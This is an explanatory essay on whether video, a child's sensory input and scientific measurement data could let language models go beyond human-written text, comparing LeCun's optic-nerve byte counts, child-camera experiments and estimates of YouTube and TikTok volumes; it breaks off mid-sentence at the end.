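# Video, sensory and scientific measurement data as routes past human-authored text

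## What counts as data that no human wrote

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from writing. Developers train them on web pages, books, articles and computer code to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it. Nearly all of this material records something a person noticed and put into words. This raises the question of whether a model trained this way can learn more than people have written. One proposed way to go beyond human writing is to train on data that nobody composed, such as video, the sensory stream of a child or a robot, or the readings of scientific instruments.

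### The imitation ceiling

The imitation ceiling is the claimed limit on a model trained only to match what people wrote. A perfect match would reproduce the writers' mistakes along with their knowledge, so, the argument goes, the model cannot reliably exceed what they knew or could do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove it for an idealised case. Suppose k experts answer the same questions, and a model with unlimited data learns to reproduce the mix of their answers exactly. Where a quarter of the experts would say A, the model says A a quarter of the time. Its expected score is then the average of theirs:

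score of model = (score of expert 1 + … + score of expert k) / k

An average never exceeds its largest member, so at least one expert does as well as the model or better.

The proof fails once the model stops answering in proportion. A language model's "temperature" is a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely answer. Near zero, it gives that answer almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts, and a majority can be right even when its members are often wrong individually. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small chess models on records of games from the online server Lichess, keeping only players up to a chosen rating. The models saw the moves and results but not the board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models whose teachers were rated at most 1000 and at most 1300 both played at about 1500. A third model, with a cap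 of 1500, did not outplay its teachers. Zhang and colleagues connect that failure with a lack of diversity in its data, since a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more ways a model can outperform any individual expert it learns from. People tend to write about what they know, so a model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. It can also combine facts that no single writer knew together. If one person knows which town a composer came from and another knows which country the town is in, the model can work out the composer's country. The voting effect alone can be large. When the researchers invented 100 experts who each had only 20% of a set of facts right, a model trained on their combined output answered more than 80% of the queries correctly, because the experts agreed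 on the right answers more often than on any particular wrong one.

So the best individual writer does not set the ceiling. A weaker limit remains, since in all of these cases the model combined things that people already knew. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on AI safety, makes a similar distinction. A model that predicts people, instead of merely copying the ones it has seen, might produce work that none of those people could, for instance by predicting what humans would write under other conditions. Its work would still be limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

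Silver and Sutton (2025) make a stronger claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Both are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which an AI program learns by trial and error. They argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, so imitating that data cannot produce them. Physics World reported that Silver told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving AI existing human knowledge does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

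Another reason to look beyond text is that text is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token, the unit a model reads or predicts, is about 0.8 of a word in English text. They expected language models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

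The 300 trillion figure is less certain than it looks, and it counts some text more than once. In the full version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues start from roughly 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, judge that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on, and then scale the result up because a model can benefit from reading the same text several times. In 2022, they forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and scientific papers.

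Text is also selective, and adding more of it does not fix that. A recipe writer tells the cook to knead the dough until it is smooth, but leaves out how the dough pushes back against the hand, which is hard to put into words and which the writer had no reason to describe. Villalobos and colleagues, who study the supply of text, reach a related conclusion that models will probably need to learn from sensory observation or real-world experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world.

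### Perceptual, measurement and interaction data

The non-text data discussed here is of three kinds, all of which could be collected in a kitchen with a kettle. Perceptual data records the world as a sense organ or camera receives it, such as video from a camera on the shelf. Measurement data consists of instrument readings, such as the water's temperature logged every second. Scientific examples include X-ray diffraction patterns, satellite readings of radiation from the atmosphere, and gene sequences. Interaction data pairs what a robot or person sensed with the actions taken and their results. A robot produces it by reaching for the kettle's switch, pressing it, and recording what its cameras and joint sensors registered before and after.

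Video, instrument readings and records of actions differ in what they could add to text. A video of a kitchen shows things that anyone in the room could have seen but hardly anyone would bother to describe. Many instruments register things that no sense organ can detect, so without them there would have been nothing to describe. A record of actions helps to separate causes from coincidences. If a video showed a light coming on before every boil, a model could not easily tell from the video alone whether the light heats the water. Pressing the switch with the bulb removed would show whether the water still boils without the light.

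People can shape data even when they didn't write it. They decide where to point cameras, and engineers decide what an instrument will register and how to process the readings. Physics World lists scraped images and videos alongside writing as the material that today's AI systems take in and that Silver finds insufficient. Silver and Sutton want agents that act and observe the consequences, so their argument mainly supports interaction data and only partly supports training on recorded video.

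### How a model learns without labels

Most of this data comes without descriptions, and paying people to label it would reintroduce human authorship. Self-supervised learning avoids this by using part of the data itself as the label. The training program hides that part, the model assigns a probability to each thing the hidden part might be, and the program adjusts the model to make the actual content more probable. The hidden part is usually the next token in text, while in video it can be a patch of a frame or the frames that come next.

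The same recipe therefore runs on sentences, pixels or temperature readings. But adding them all up in bytes, the obvious common unit, is badly misleading.

### Why bytes are not information

A byte is eight binary digits of storage. How much a message tells its receiver depends on how far the receiver could have guessed it. The standard measure is entropy, the average surprise of a source, in bits:

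H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible symbol, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. Redundancy is the share of a signal that could be predicted from the rest, and so adds no information.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a guessing game to estimate how much information English carries and how much of it is redundant. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the right letter after each miss. Language models do the same kind of guessing on a vast scale. In one run the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69%. Shannon pointed out that a sender could transmit only the missed letters, since an identical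 guesser at the other end could fill in the rest, which makes good prediction equivalent to good compression. He estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, compared with 4.7 if all 26 letters were equally likely, and that it is roughly 75% redundant.

Video is far more redundant than that. Take one minute of the kitchen in high definition: 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three bytes of colour for each pixel, 30 frames a second. Multiplied out, this comes to 11.2 billion bytes. Most of them repeat what came just before, because the wall behind the kettle has not changed. A streaming service that sends the minute at 5 megabits a second, an ordinary rate for such video, needs 37.5 million bytes, about a three-hundredth of the original. (Compression of this sort also discards detail that viewers will not miss, so the smaller figure is not the entropy either.)

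| The same minute of video | Size |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 11,200,000,000 bytes |
| Compressed for streaming | 37,500,000 bytes |
| Text tokens, at the rate Villalobos and colleagues assume | 1,800 tokens, or about 7,200 bytes of text |
| A viewer's report | about 24 tokens, or 88 bytes |

The viewer's report in the last row reads: "A woman fills a kettle at the sink and switches it on, and a cat jumps onto the counter." The minute's raw pixels take up more than a hundred million times as much data as that sentence.

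The token figure is questionable. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as one image and an image as 30 tokens of text. They chose 30 as a middle value between an estimate that an image holds at least as much information as about three text tokens and the hundreds of tokens that image models commonly use. A minute of video would hold 180 tokens at three per image and 18,000 at 300. They also suggest that nearly all the useful information in a video might be in the speech, which supplies at most four or five tokens a second. Any comparison of video with text in tokens depends on a choice of this kind, even if it is unstated.

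Even an exact measurement of entropy would not show how much a model could learn from data. A minute of random coloured static does not compress at all, so all 11.2 billion of its bytes count as information in Shannon's sense, although there is nothing in it to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This excludes whatever remains unpredictable to that observer, such as the output of a random-number generator or a chaotic system. The paper offers practical ways to estimate epiplexity and reports that the estimates track how well models perform after training. If this holds up widely, epiplexity would come much closer than any row of the table to measuring what a model can learn from a minute of kitchen video.

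Such a measure would have to count the regularities in the video that a model could in principle learn but the viewer did not report, such as how the stream of water bends as the kettle tilts or how the cat crouches before it jumps. The amount lies somewhere between the viewer's 88 bytes and the streaming service's 37.5 million. The case for learning from video depends on there being a great deal of this information. Showing that a small child's eyes take in more bytes than a language model's training text contains does not by itself show that there is a great deal of it.

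### Two senses of exceeding the experts

The claim that a model has surpassed human experts can mean that it predicts an outcome better than they do, or that it has learned a law or concept that no expert knows. For example, a model trained on sensor logs from thousands of bridges might identify the crack that will grow next more often than any engineer does. Counting its hits and misses would be enough to show that it predicts better, but not that it had found a principle of metal fatigue missing from the textbooks. It could be weighing a hundred familiar signs more consistently than a tired inspector can.

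As far as the experiment shows, the chess models of Zhang and colleagues beat their teachers only in the predictive sense. They made fewer blunders, but nobody claims that they had new ideas about chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, is a better candidate for the other sense. Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. The fact that people could adopt these strategies is good evidence that AlphaZero had discovered something about the games beyond how to get a high score.

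To explain discovery, Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago. It would have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and more text from the same period would only have confirmed that explanation. They argue that people moved on through contact with the world, by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles in light of the results. This is a persuasive account of where new concepts came from, but it is less clear that a model would also arrive at them if it only received the results and did none of the hypothesising.

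Moving beyond human text also replaces one limit with another. Silver and Sutton object to training in which an expert judges a cake recipe on paper, because the model can then never find a recipe better than the expert can recognise. They would have someone eat the cake and report the result. That report is a form of ground truth, the independently obtained answer against which a prediction is scored. In science, ground truth usually comes from an instrument, which limits the model as the writer did. If a kettle's temperature probe reads one degree too warm, a model that predicts its readings perfectly will be one degree wrong about the water. Random errors average out over many readings, much as separate blunders by different chess players do, but an error common to every probe remains, like a misconception shared by all writers. The data also omits whatever the probe was not built to detect.

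Three questions apply to any source proposed as a route past human text: how much of the data exists, what it holds that text lacks, and what ability a model gains by training on it. Abundant data may still add little to what text holds or to what a model can do. Astronomy and genomics produce millions of terabytes a year, but Villalobos and colleagues could not say whether such data would be of lasting use to language models, because much of it is redundant or noisy and nobody knows how much it would improve a model's command of text.

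## A child's eyesight compared with a language model's text

The best-known argument for training on perceptual data compares the number of bytes that reach a small child's brain through the eyes with the number in a language model's training text. It comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He has presented it with two sets of numbers, the first showing that the child receives far more data than the model and the second showing almost equal amounts.

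### LeCun's two calculations

The first version appears in a lecture that LeCun (2024) titled *Objective-Driven AI* and gave at the University of Washington in January of that year. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. The optic nerves, which run from the eyes to the brain, contain about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 megabytes a second for both eyes:

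2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 57,600,000 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun compared this with the training data of a language model, 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it. He concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data. When he repeated the lecture at Harvard in March, he added that a child sees more data than the model was trained on within 300 hours, which is less than a month of waking life.

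LeCun presented the second version in a 2025 seminar talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, and again in a 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models*. Three of its assumptions differ from those in the first version.

| | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
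| **Bytes through the eyes** | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tokens of training text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Bytes of text** | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes seen for each byte of text | 58 (LeCun rounds to 50) | 1.3 |

The child's lead shrank by a factor of 45, but only a factor of three came from models training on more text. Another factor of 1.5 came from counting three bytes per token instead of two. Two bytes can number 65,536 tokens, and a larger vocabulary needs a third byte. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), a blog post that attempts a similar comparison for Meta's model Llama 65B, uses two bytes for this reason. The remaining factor of ten came from a lower guess about the nerve fibres, which LeCun's slides don't explain.

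LeCun's conclusion hardly changed. In March 2024, he inferred that most of what people learn comes from observing and interacting with the real world, not from language (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). His 2025 and 2026 slides still end with the claim that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, and the 2026 slide is headed "Why Human-Level AI Requires Real-World Data". A lead of 58 to 1 at least appears to support that conclusion, but a lead of 1.3 to 1 is well within the error of the estimate.

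LeCun sometimes emphasizes time instead. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using a third rate, about one megabyte a second for the optic nerve, and remarking that the child takes in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in four years instead of 400,000. But the 400,000 years are the time a person would need to read the text. That figure reflects how slowly people take in bytes by reading, which doesn't limit a computer that gets through the whole collection in a few months of training.

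### What the eye sends to the brain

Each fibre of the optic nerve comes from a ganglion cell in the retina, which signals in brief electrical spikes. Researchers can measure how much information a cell sends by showing the retina changing patterns of light, recording the spikes, and calculating how far the spikes narrow down which pattern was shown. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gathers several such measurements. In guinea pigs, one group of cells sent about 21 bits a second and a more sluggish group about 13. In rabbits looking at flashing spots, four types of cell sent between 1.8 and 3 bits a second.

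LeCun's original 10 bytes a second is 80 bits, nearly four times the highest of these averages. His revised figure of one byte, or 8 bits, falls between the averages for rabbits and guinea pigs, so his revised calculation is better. It is still an extrapolation from animals, and the rate depends on what the animal's retina is shown.

Other researchers' estimates of the flow through the whole visual system vary widely depending on where they measure it. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that about 10 billion bits a second arrive at the retina, a million leave it, and only 10,000 reach layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes enter the cortex. LeCun told Fridman that 10¹⁵ bytes had reached the child's visual cortex. At 10,000 bits a second, the total would be about 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes, some 16,000 times less.

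Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) gives the widest gap. They estimate that the human senses gather at least a billion bits a second, while human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. The sensory figure starts from the cones, the light-sensitive cells used for daytime vision. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives the calculation: each cone puts out about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second.

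The behavioural figure, by contrast, counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. A fast typist produces about ten letters a second, which at Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter of English comes to about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in other activities, such as speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

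The next table multiplies each of these rates by LeCun's 16,000 hours and compares the result with his later figure of 9 × 10¹³ bytes for text. The rabbit and guinea pig rows assume 2 million fibres.

| Where the rate applies | Bits per second | Bytes by age four | Multiple of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light arriving at the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 800 |
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 130 |
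| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 13 |
| Optic nerves, at guinea pig rates | 2.6 to 4.2 × 10⁷ | 1.9 to 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2 to 3 |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2025 and 2026) | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 |
| Optic nerves, at rabbit rates | 3.7 to 6.0 × 10⁶ | 2.6 to 4.3 × 10¹³ | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² | 0.08 |
| Layer IV of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0008 |
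| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7 × 10⁷ | 0.0000008 |

Estimates of how much data a child receives through sight span a factor of a billion. Most of the spread comes from where the signal is measured, since the eye and brain condense it at every stage. Even estimates for the optic nerve alone differ by a factor of 160.

The last column also mixes two kinds of measurement. The animal figures measure information in Shannon's sense, while LeCun's figure for text measures storage, in which a letter usually takes eight bits. If English carries about one bit per letter, the text shrinks to roughly 1.1 × 10¹³ bytes. The child is then ahead again, by a factor of about 17 to 27 at guinea pig rates and two to four at rabbit rates. But the child's true total must be lower, because multiplying one cell's rate by 2 million assumes that every fibre carries different information, and the signals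 of neighbouring cells overlap because they respond to neighbouring parts of the same scene.

The low rate behind the 72 million bytes in the bottom row shows how little of the sensory stream any one task uses. That total shouldn't be treated as the child's real training data, because it counts only what shows up in behaviour. A child who watches a cup fall off a table may do nothing and still learn something about cups. Zheng and Meister regard the contrast between the two rates as unexplained.

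A child cannot store most of what it sees. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an upper bound for the brain's storage capacity, based on 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells at about 5 bits each. That is about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, an eighteenth of the visual input in LeCun's first version of the comparison. Learning does not require storing everything, though, and a language model does not store all of its text.

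### Objections to counting bytes

In the interview, Fridman raised the objection that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more of what matters than a byte of vision, and perhaps text alone contains enough to work out how the physical world behaves. LeCun answered that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, although a simulated one might do. He called language a very approximate representation of what people perceive and of their mental models. As an example, he said that people can picture a water bottle turned by 90 degrees without using words.

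According to Le's notes on the argument in *Model Distillation* (2025), LeCun grants that video is more redundant than text but says that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy. His reply has some merit, since a model can fill in the hidden parts of its data only if the visible parts give some clue to them.

But some kinds of redundancy are more useful than others. A blank wall is easy to predict because it looks the same in every frame, and a model learns all it can from that within a few seconds. The path of a thrown ball is also predictable, but only to a model that has learned something about gravity. Both are redundancy, and LeCun's reply works only if video has plenty of the second kind. The reply also undermines the byte count it is meant to defend. If a camera with twice the resolution films the same ball, the number of bytes goes up fourfold, but a model learns the same thing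 about gravity. LeCun's preferred designs are built to ignore the unpredictable details of a scene, so they discard many of the bytes he counts.

Another objection is that the child does not start from nothing. Evolution has shaped the eye, the wiring of the visual system and probably some expectations about objects and faces. The human genome, which carries this inheritance, has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 750 million bytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's later figure. But a small amount of inherited information about how to learn can help more than a great deal of data. If that inheritance is why children learn quickly, then training a model on everything a child sees will not give it the child's knowledge.

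Children also choose what they see. They turn towards a noise, bring a toy up to their face, and repeatedly drop a spoon from a high chair to see what happens. Much of their experience is therefore interaction data. LeCun includes interaction in his conclusion, but in his calculation he counts only the data that passes along the optic nerve. To the extent that children learn by acting, recorded video will be a poor substitute for their experience. Vision also cannot be the only way children learn about the world, since those born blind do so without any of this visual data.

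### Counting words instead

Measured in words, the comparison comes out the other way. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately generous limit on what a child hears by the age of four:

100 words per minute × 60 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days × 4 years = 105,120,000 words

The upper limit for the number of words a child hears assumes twelve hours of unbroken speech a day, and the author expects the real number to be ten or a hundred times lower. LeCun's later slides give a figure of 2 × 10¹³ words for a language model. That is about 190,000 times the child's upper limit, and probably millions of times the number of words a child actually hears.

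Michael Frank, a Stanford University psychologist who studies how children learn language, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that the models of that time received four or five orders of magnitude more language data than children do. He suggested three possible reasons why children need so much less: they may begin with some concepts already in place, they connect words with what they see and hear, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them.

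Connecting words with sight and sound, inheriting concepts, and taking part in conversation could each let a child learn from fewer words than a language model. Only the first directly supports LeCun, and the word count alone cannot show which of the three is responsible. A more direct test is to train a model on what a child saw and heard, without the inherited concepts or the conversation, and measure how much it learns.

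### Models trained on a child's view

In the SAYCam project, three young children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week, starting at around six months old. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used one child's recordings in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, published in *Science* in 2024. From 61 hours of video, they took about 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things adults said to the child.

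The model has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. Training moves the two lists closer together when the picture and the utterance come from the same moment, and further apart when they don't. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the lists for the word and for pictures of balls should end up close together, even though no one tells the model which object the word refers to.

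Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's own recordings and had it choose the match. Across 22 categories it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they scrambled which utterances went with which frames before training, the score fell to 26.7%, so the model was learning from the pairing. CLIP, a much larger model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7% on the same test.

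That is a good result for so little data, because 61 hours is less than half of one per cent of the waking time in LeCun's calculation. However, the test used familiar rooms and toys. On pictures of objects from 64 categories against a plain white background, the model scored 34.7%, not very far above chance. The model was also given written transcripts, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. It saw still frames, so it had little opportunity to learn about motion or words for actions. The test covered only the names of visible things, which are a small part of what a two-year-old can say and understand.

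The experiment is also limited as evidence that models can get past human text, because the utterances are human language and the correct answers are words that adults already use. It shows that a model can learn some word meanings from one child's experience without being built specially for the purpose. It does not show a model learning anything from the video that the parents did not know.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained models on 200 hours of video from one SAYCam child, without speech or labels. On tasks such as recognising objects, their best models reached on average about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had chosen and sorted. Other models, trained to fill in missing parts of a picture, could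 continue the rough outline, colour and texture of a half-hidden object but struggled with its finer details. Results from the other two children were similar. This is evidence against the view that a learner needs a lot of built-in knowledge to start learning to see, although the considerable gap in performance still needs explaining.

One possible explanation was that SAYCam was too small and its pictures too poor. The BabyView project, on which Frank also works, set out to improve on both. *The BabyView dataset* (Bria Long and colleagues, 2024) describes an initial 493 hours of high-resolution video from children between six months and five years old, recorded at home and in a preschool. A later release has 868 hours. The cameras capture more of the scene above and below the child's line of sight, and they have motion sensors that record head movement.

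Long and colleagues trained vision models on the pictures and language models on the transcribed speech, and tested them on grammar, object recognition, judging depth and separating a picture into its parts. Performance improved with more data in each area, but even with better cameras and more hours of footage, it remained below that of models trained on curated collections. The shortfall was greatest in vision, where LeCun's argument implies there should be a benefit. The 868 hours are only about a twentieth of a child's waking time over four years, and they come from many different children, so the full experiment suggested by LeCun's calculation would need far more footage of a single child.

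Part of the difficulty may be that everyday speech seldom matches what is in view. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models* (2025), Alvin Tan and colleagues used CLIP to score how well the words spoken near a child fitted the picture from the child's camera. They found that close matches, such as the textbook case of someone saying "look at the ball" when a ball is in front of the child, were rarer than in the captioned pictures used to train AI systems. Someone who writes a caption has already decided what in the picture is worth naming, while a child mostly has to work that out from people who are talking about something else.

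## How much video, image and sensor data exists

Researchers have used head-mounted cameras to record hundreds of hours of what children see. The public internet has billions of hours of video, and most attempts to measure it start with YouTube.

### Hours of public video

For most of its history, YouTube did not publish a count of its videos. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, found a way to estimate it by taking a random sample. Every YouTube video has a random identifier, one of 2⁶⁴ possible numbers (about 18.4 quintillion). Trying identifiers at random and counting how many lead to a video gives an estimate of the total:

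number of videos ≈ 2⁶⁴ × (videos found ÷ identifiers tried)

Finding each video took more than a billion guesses, and collecting about 10,000 videos took months on a university computing cluster. With that many videos, chance alone would put the count off by only about 2%.

Zuckerman and McGrady (2026), in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, give a later figure of 15 billion public videos in mid-2024, with a mean length of 558 seconds:

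15,000,000,000 × 558 seconds ≈ 8.4 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 2.3 billion hours

That would take more than 265,000 years to watch. On its twentieth anniversary in 2025, YouTube announced "over 20 billion uploaded videos". The researchers ran their estimate again the next day and got 19.4 billion, which is close, especially since their method finds only public videos. *TubeCensus* (2026) uses a different approach to get a lower limit of about 4.9 billion videos, based on the 106 million channels it identifies and an average of 46.3 videos per channel.

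Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports a more recent count by the research firm Omdia. The Epoch AI figures in the table come from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024).

| Estimate | Date | Videos | Mean length | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman and McGrady | mid-2024 | 15 billion | 558 seconds | 2.3 billion |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 14 billion | 615 seconds | 2.4 billion |
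| Omdia | end of 2025 | 29 billion | 305 seconds (implied) | 2.5 billion |

The number of videos nearly doubled while the hours hardly changed. According to the broadcasting trade site IBC, Shorts, which last three minutes at most, now make up over 90% of new uploads. Even so, the bottom row looks low, because it implies that the 14 billion extra videos average about 33 seconds. If a tenth of them were as long as the old average, their mean length would be at least 56 seconds.

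Estimates of the total amount of video on the internet are less certain. Epoch AI estimates about 10 trillion seconds, or 2.8 billion hours. It reasons that the total is unlikely to be much greater than YouTube's because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic. But that share is small enough that other sites could hold much more video, and traffic measures how much people watch rather than how much they upload.

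TikTok alone casts doubt on the assumption. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) describes a method that captures more than 99% of public posts, and estimates that users made 269 million posts in 24 hours in April 2024. YouTube reports just over 20 million uploads a day. For *SILC* (2026), 100 TikTok users handed over their viewing histories, and the median video lasted 23 seconds. If uploads averaged the same length, TikTok would gain:

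269,000,000 × 23 seconds × 365 days ≈ 630 million hours a year

At that rate, TikTok would match YouTube's stock in about four years. The rate is a rough estimate because the videos people watch differ from those they upload, and some posts are photographs. It may be too low, because a quarter of the watched videos ran for a minute or more, which pulls the mean length above the median. The public total is probably well above Epoch AI's figure, though still in the billions of hours.

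Epoch AI estimates that about 10 trillion still images exist, based on people taking roughly a trillion pictures a year. Many of those pictures never leave a phone, so the number on the public web must be smaller. Public audio, excluding audio that duplicates a video's soundtrack, totals 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds. Podcasts account for about 350 billion of those seconds, and songs on Spotify for 24 billion.

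### From hours to tokens

Villalobos and colleagues counted a second of video as 30 text tokens. In its work on scaling, Epoch AI makes a central guess of 22. It counts a second of video as one picture, and starts from a program that encodes a small picture as 32 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹). Each of these tokens carries at most 11 bits, while a token from a text vocabulary of 65,536 (2¹⁶) carries up to 16, so the picture is worth 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

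V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model from Meta, uses far more tokens. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) sample four frames a second and cut each into patches 16 pixels square. Each token combines the patches at the same position in two consecutive frames. A 256-by-256-pixel frame has 256 patches, and a second of video has two pairs of frames, so the model processes 512 tokens a second. Late in training, the researchers also use 512-by-512-pixel frames, which quadruples the rate to 2,048.

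The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained the model in *Emu3.5* (2025) on over 10 trillion tokens, most of them from about 790 years of internet video. That is around 400 tokens per second of video, including transcribed speech.

The next table applies each rate to the 8.4 trillion seconds of video on YouTube in 2024 and compares the result with the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for public text.

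| Way of counting | Tokens per second | Tokens in all of YouTube | Multiple of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, lowest (slow speech only) | 2 | 17 trillion | 0.06 |
| Epoch AI, central | 22 | 180 trillion | 0.6 |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 30 | 250 trillion | 0.8 |
| *Emu3.5* | 400 | 3,300 trillion | 11 |
| V-JEPA 2, small frames | 512 | 4,300 trillion | 14 |
| V-JEPA 2, large frames | 2,048 | 17,000 trillion | 57 |

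The choice of tokeniser, the program that turns frames into tokens, changes the estimate by a factor of a thousand, while adding TikTok and every other platform might change it by a factor of two or three. Whether video outweighs text therefore depends mostly on the tokeniser. The comparison also slightly favours video, because Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the text figure for quality and repeated use, but the table does not adjust the YouTube figure for either.

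The sparse counts leave out much of what makes video different from photographs. At one frame a second, a cup that falls off a table is on the table in one frame and on the floor in the next. A model trained on such frames could learn that cups end up on floors, but not how they fall. The dense counts include the fall, but they also include hundreds of tokens a second for the unchanging wall behind the cup.

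Using many tokens for each second of video also takes far more computing. The largest text collection Epoch AI knew of in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. At 512 tokens a second, YouTube has nearly 290 times as many. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the size of the model, and a common rule of thumb is to increase both in proportion. A developer who followed it would need about 290 × 290, or over 80,000, times as much computing to train on YouTube as on the text collection. Processing all of YouTube is therefore practical only with far fewer tokens per second, and at that rate YouTube has no more tokens than the stock of text.

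Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 shows how the effects of such choices multiply. It estimates 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens across text, images, video and audio. One way to reach the upper end starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6,000 trillion. The calculation then assumes that the stock doubles by 2030, filters remove 80% of it, and developers train on the rest ten times. Most estimates of the hours of video differ by only a small factor, but each of the other steps is a guess.

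### Scientific archives

Scientific instruments produce enormous files, but their archives contain fewer tokens than their reputation suggests. A satellite that photographed all 150 million square kilometres of the Earth's land every five days, with pixels 10 metres across, would produce 1.5 trillion pixels per pass. If each patch of 16 by 16 pixels counts as one token, that is about 6 billion tokens per pass and around 430 billion per year. Pixels one metre across would raise the yearly total a hundredfold, to 43 trillion. Much of each new pass would show clouds or land that had not changed since the last one.

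By the same method, a telescope camera with 3 billion pixels that took 1,000 pictures every night would produce about 4 trillion tokens a year. Most of them would represent dark sky and stars already in earlier pictures. Astronomers want this repetition so they can find the rare object that has moved or changed brightness, but a model learning to predict the images would gain little from most of it.

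Epoch AI expects biological archives to hold tens of trillions of tokens after duplicates are removed, perhaps a tenth of the stock of text. Public databases contain billions of protein sequences and petabytes of genetic code (a petabyte is a million billion bytes), but only up to 0.4% of the human genome varies between individuals. After the first genome of 3 billion letters, each further person therefore adds at most about 12 million letters that could differ.

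These totals are too small to keep general-purpose models supplied once text runs out, even if the data proved useful to them. The data can still be used for science. For example, a model that predicts the weather needs only weather data, and a few trillion tokens of it may be plenty.

### What a developer can use

Much of YouTube would teach a model little about the physical world. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a summary of the sampling study, describes slideshows of still photographs, recorded video calls and three-second clips of ceremonies without context. When the researchers watched and classified part of the sample, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games, although uploaders had put under 13% in the gaming category. Much game footage records human design, because programmers wrote the physics of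 the world it shows.

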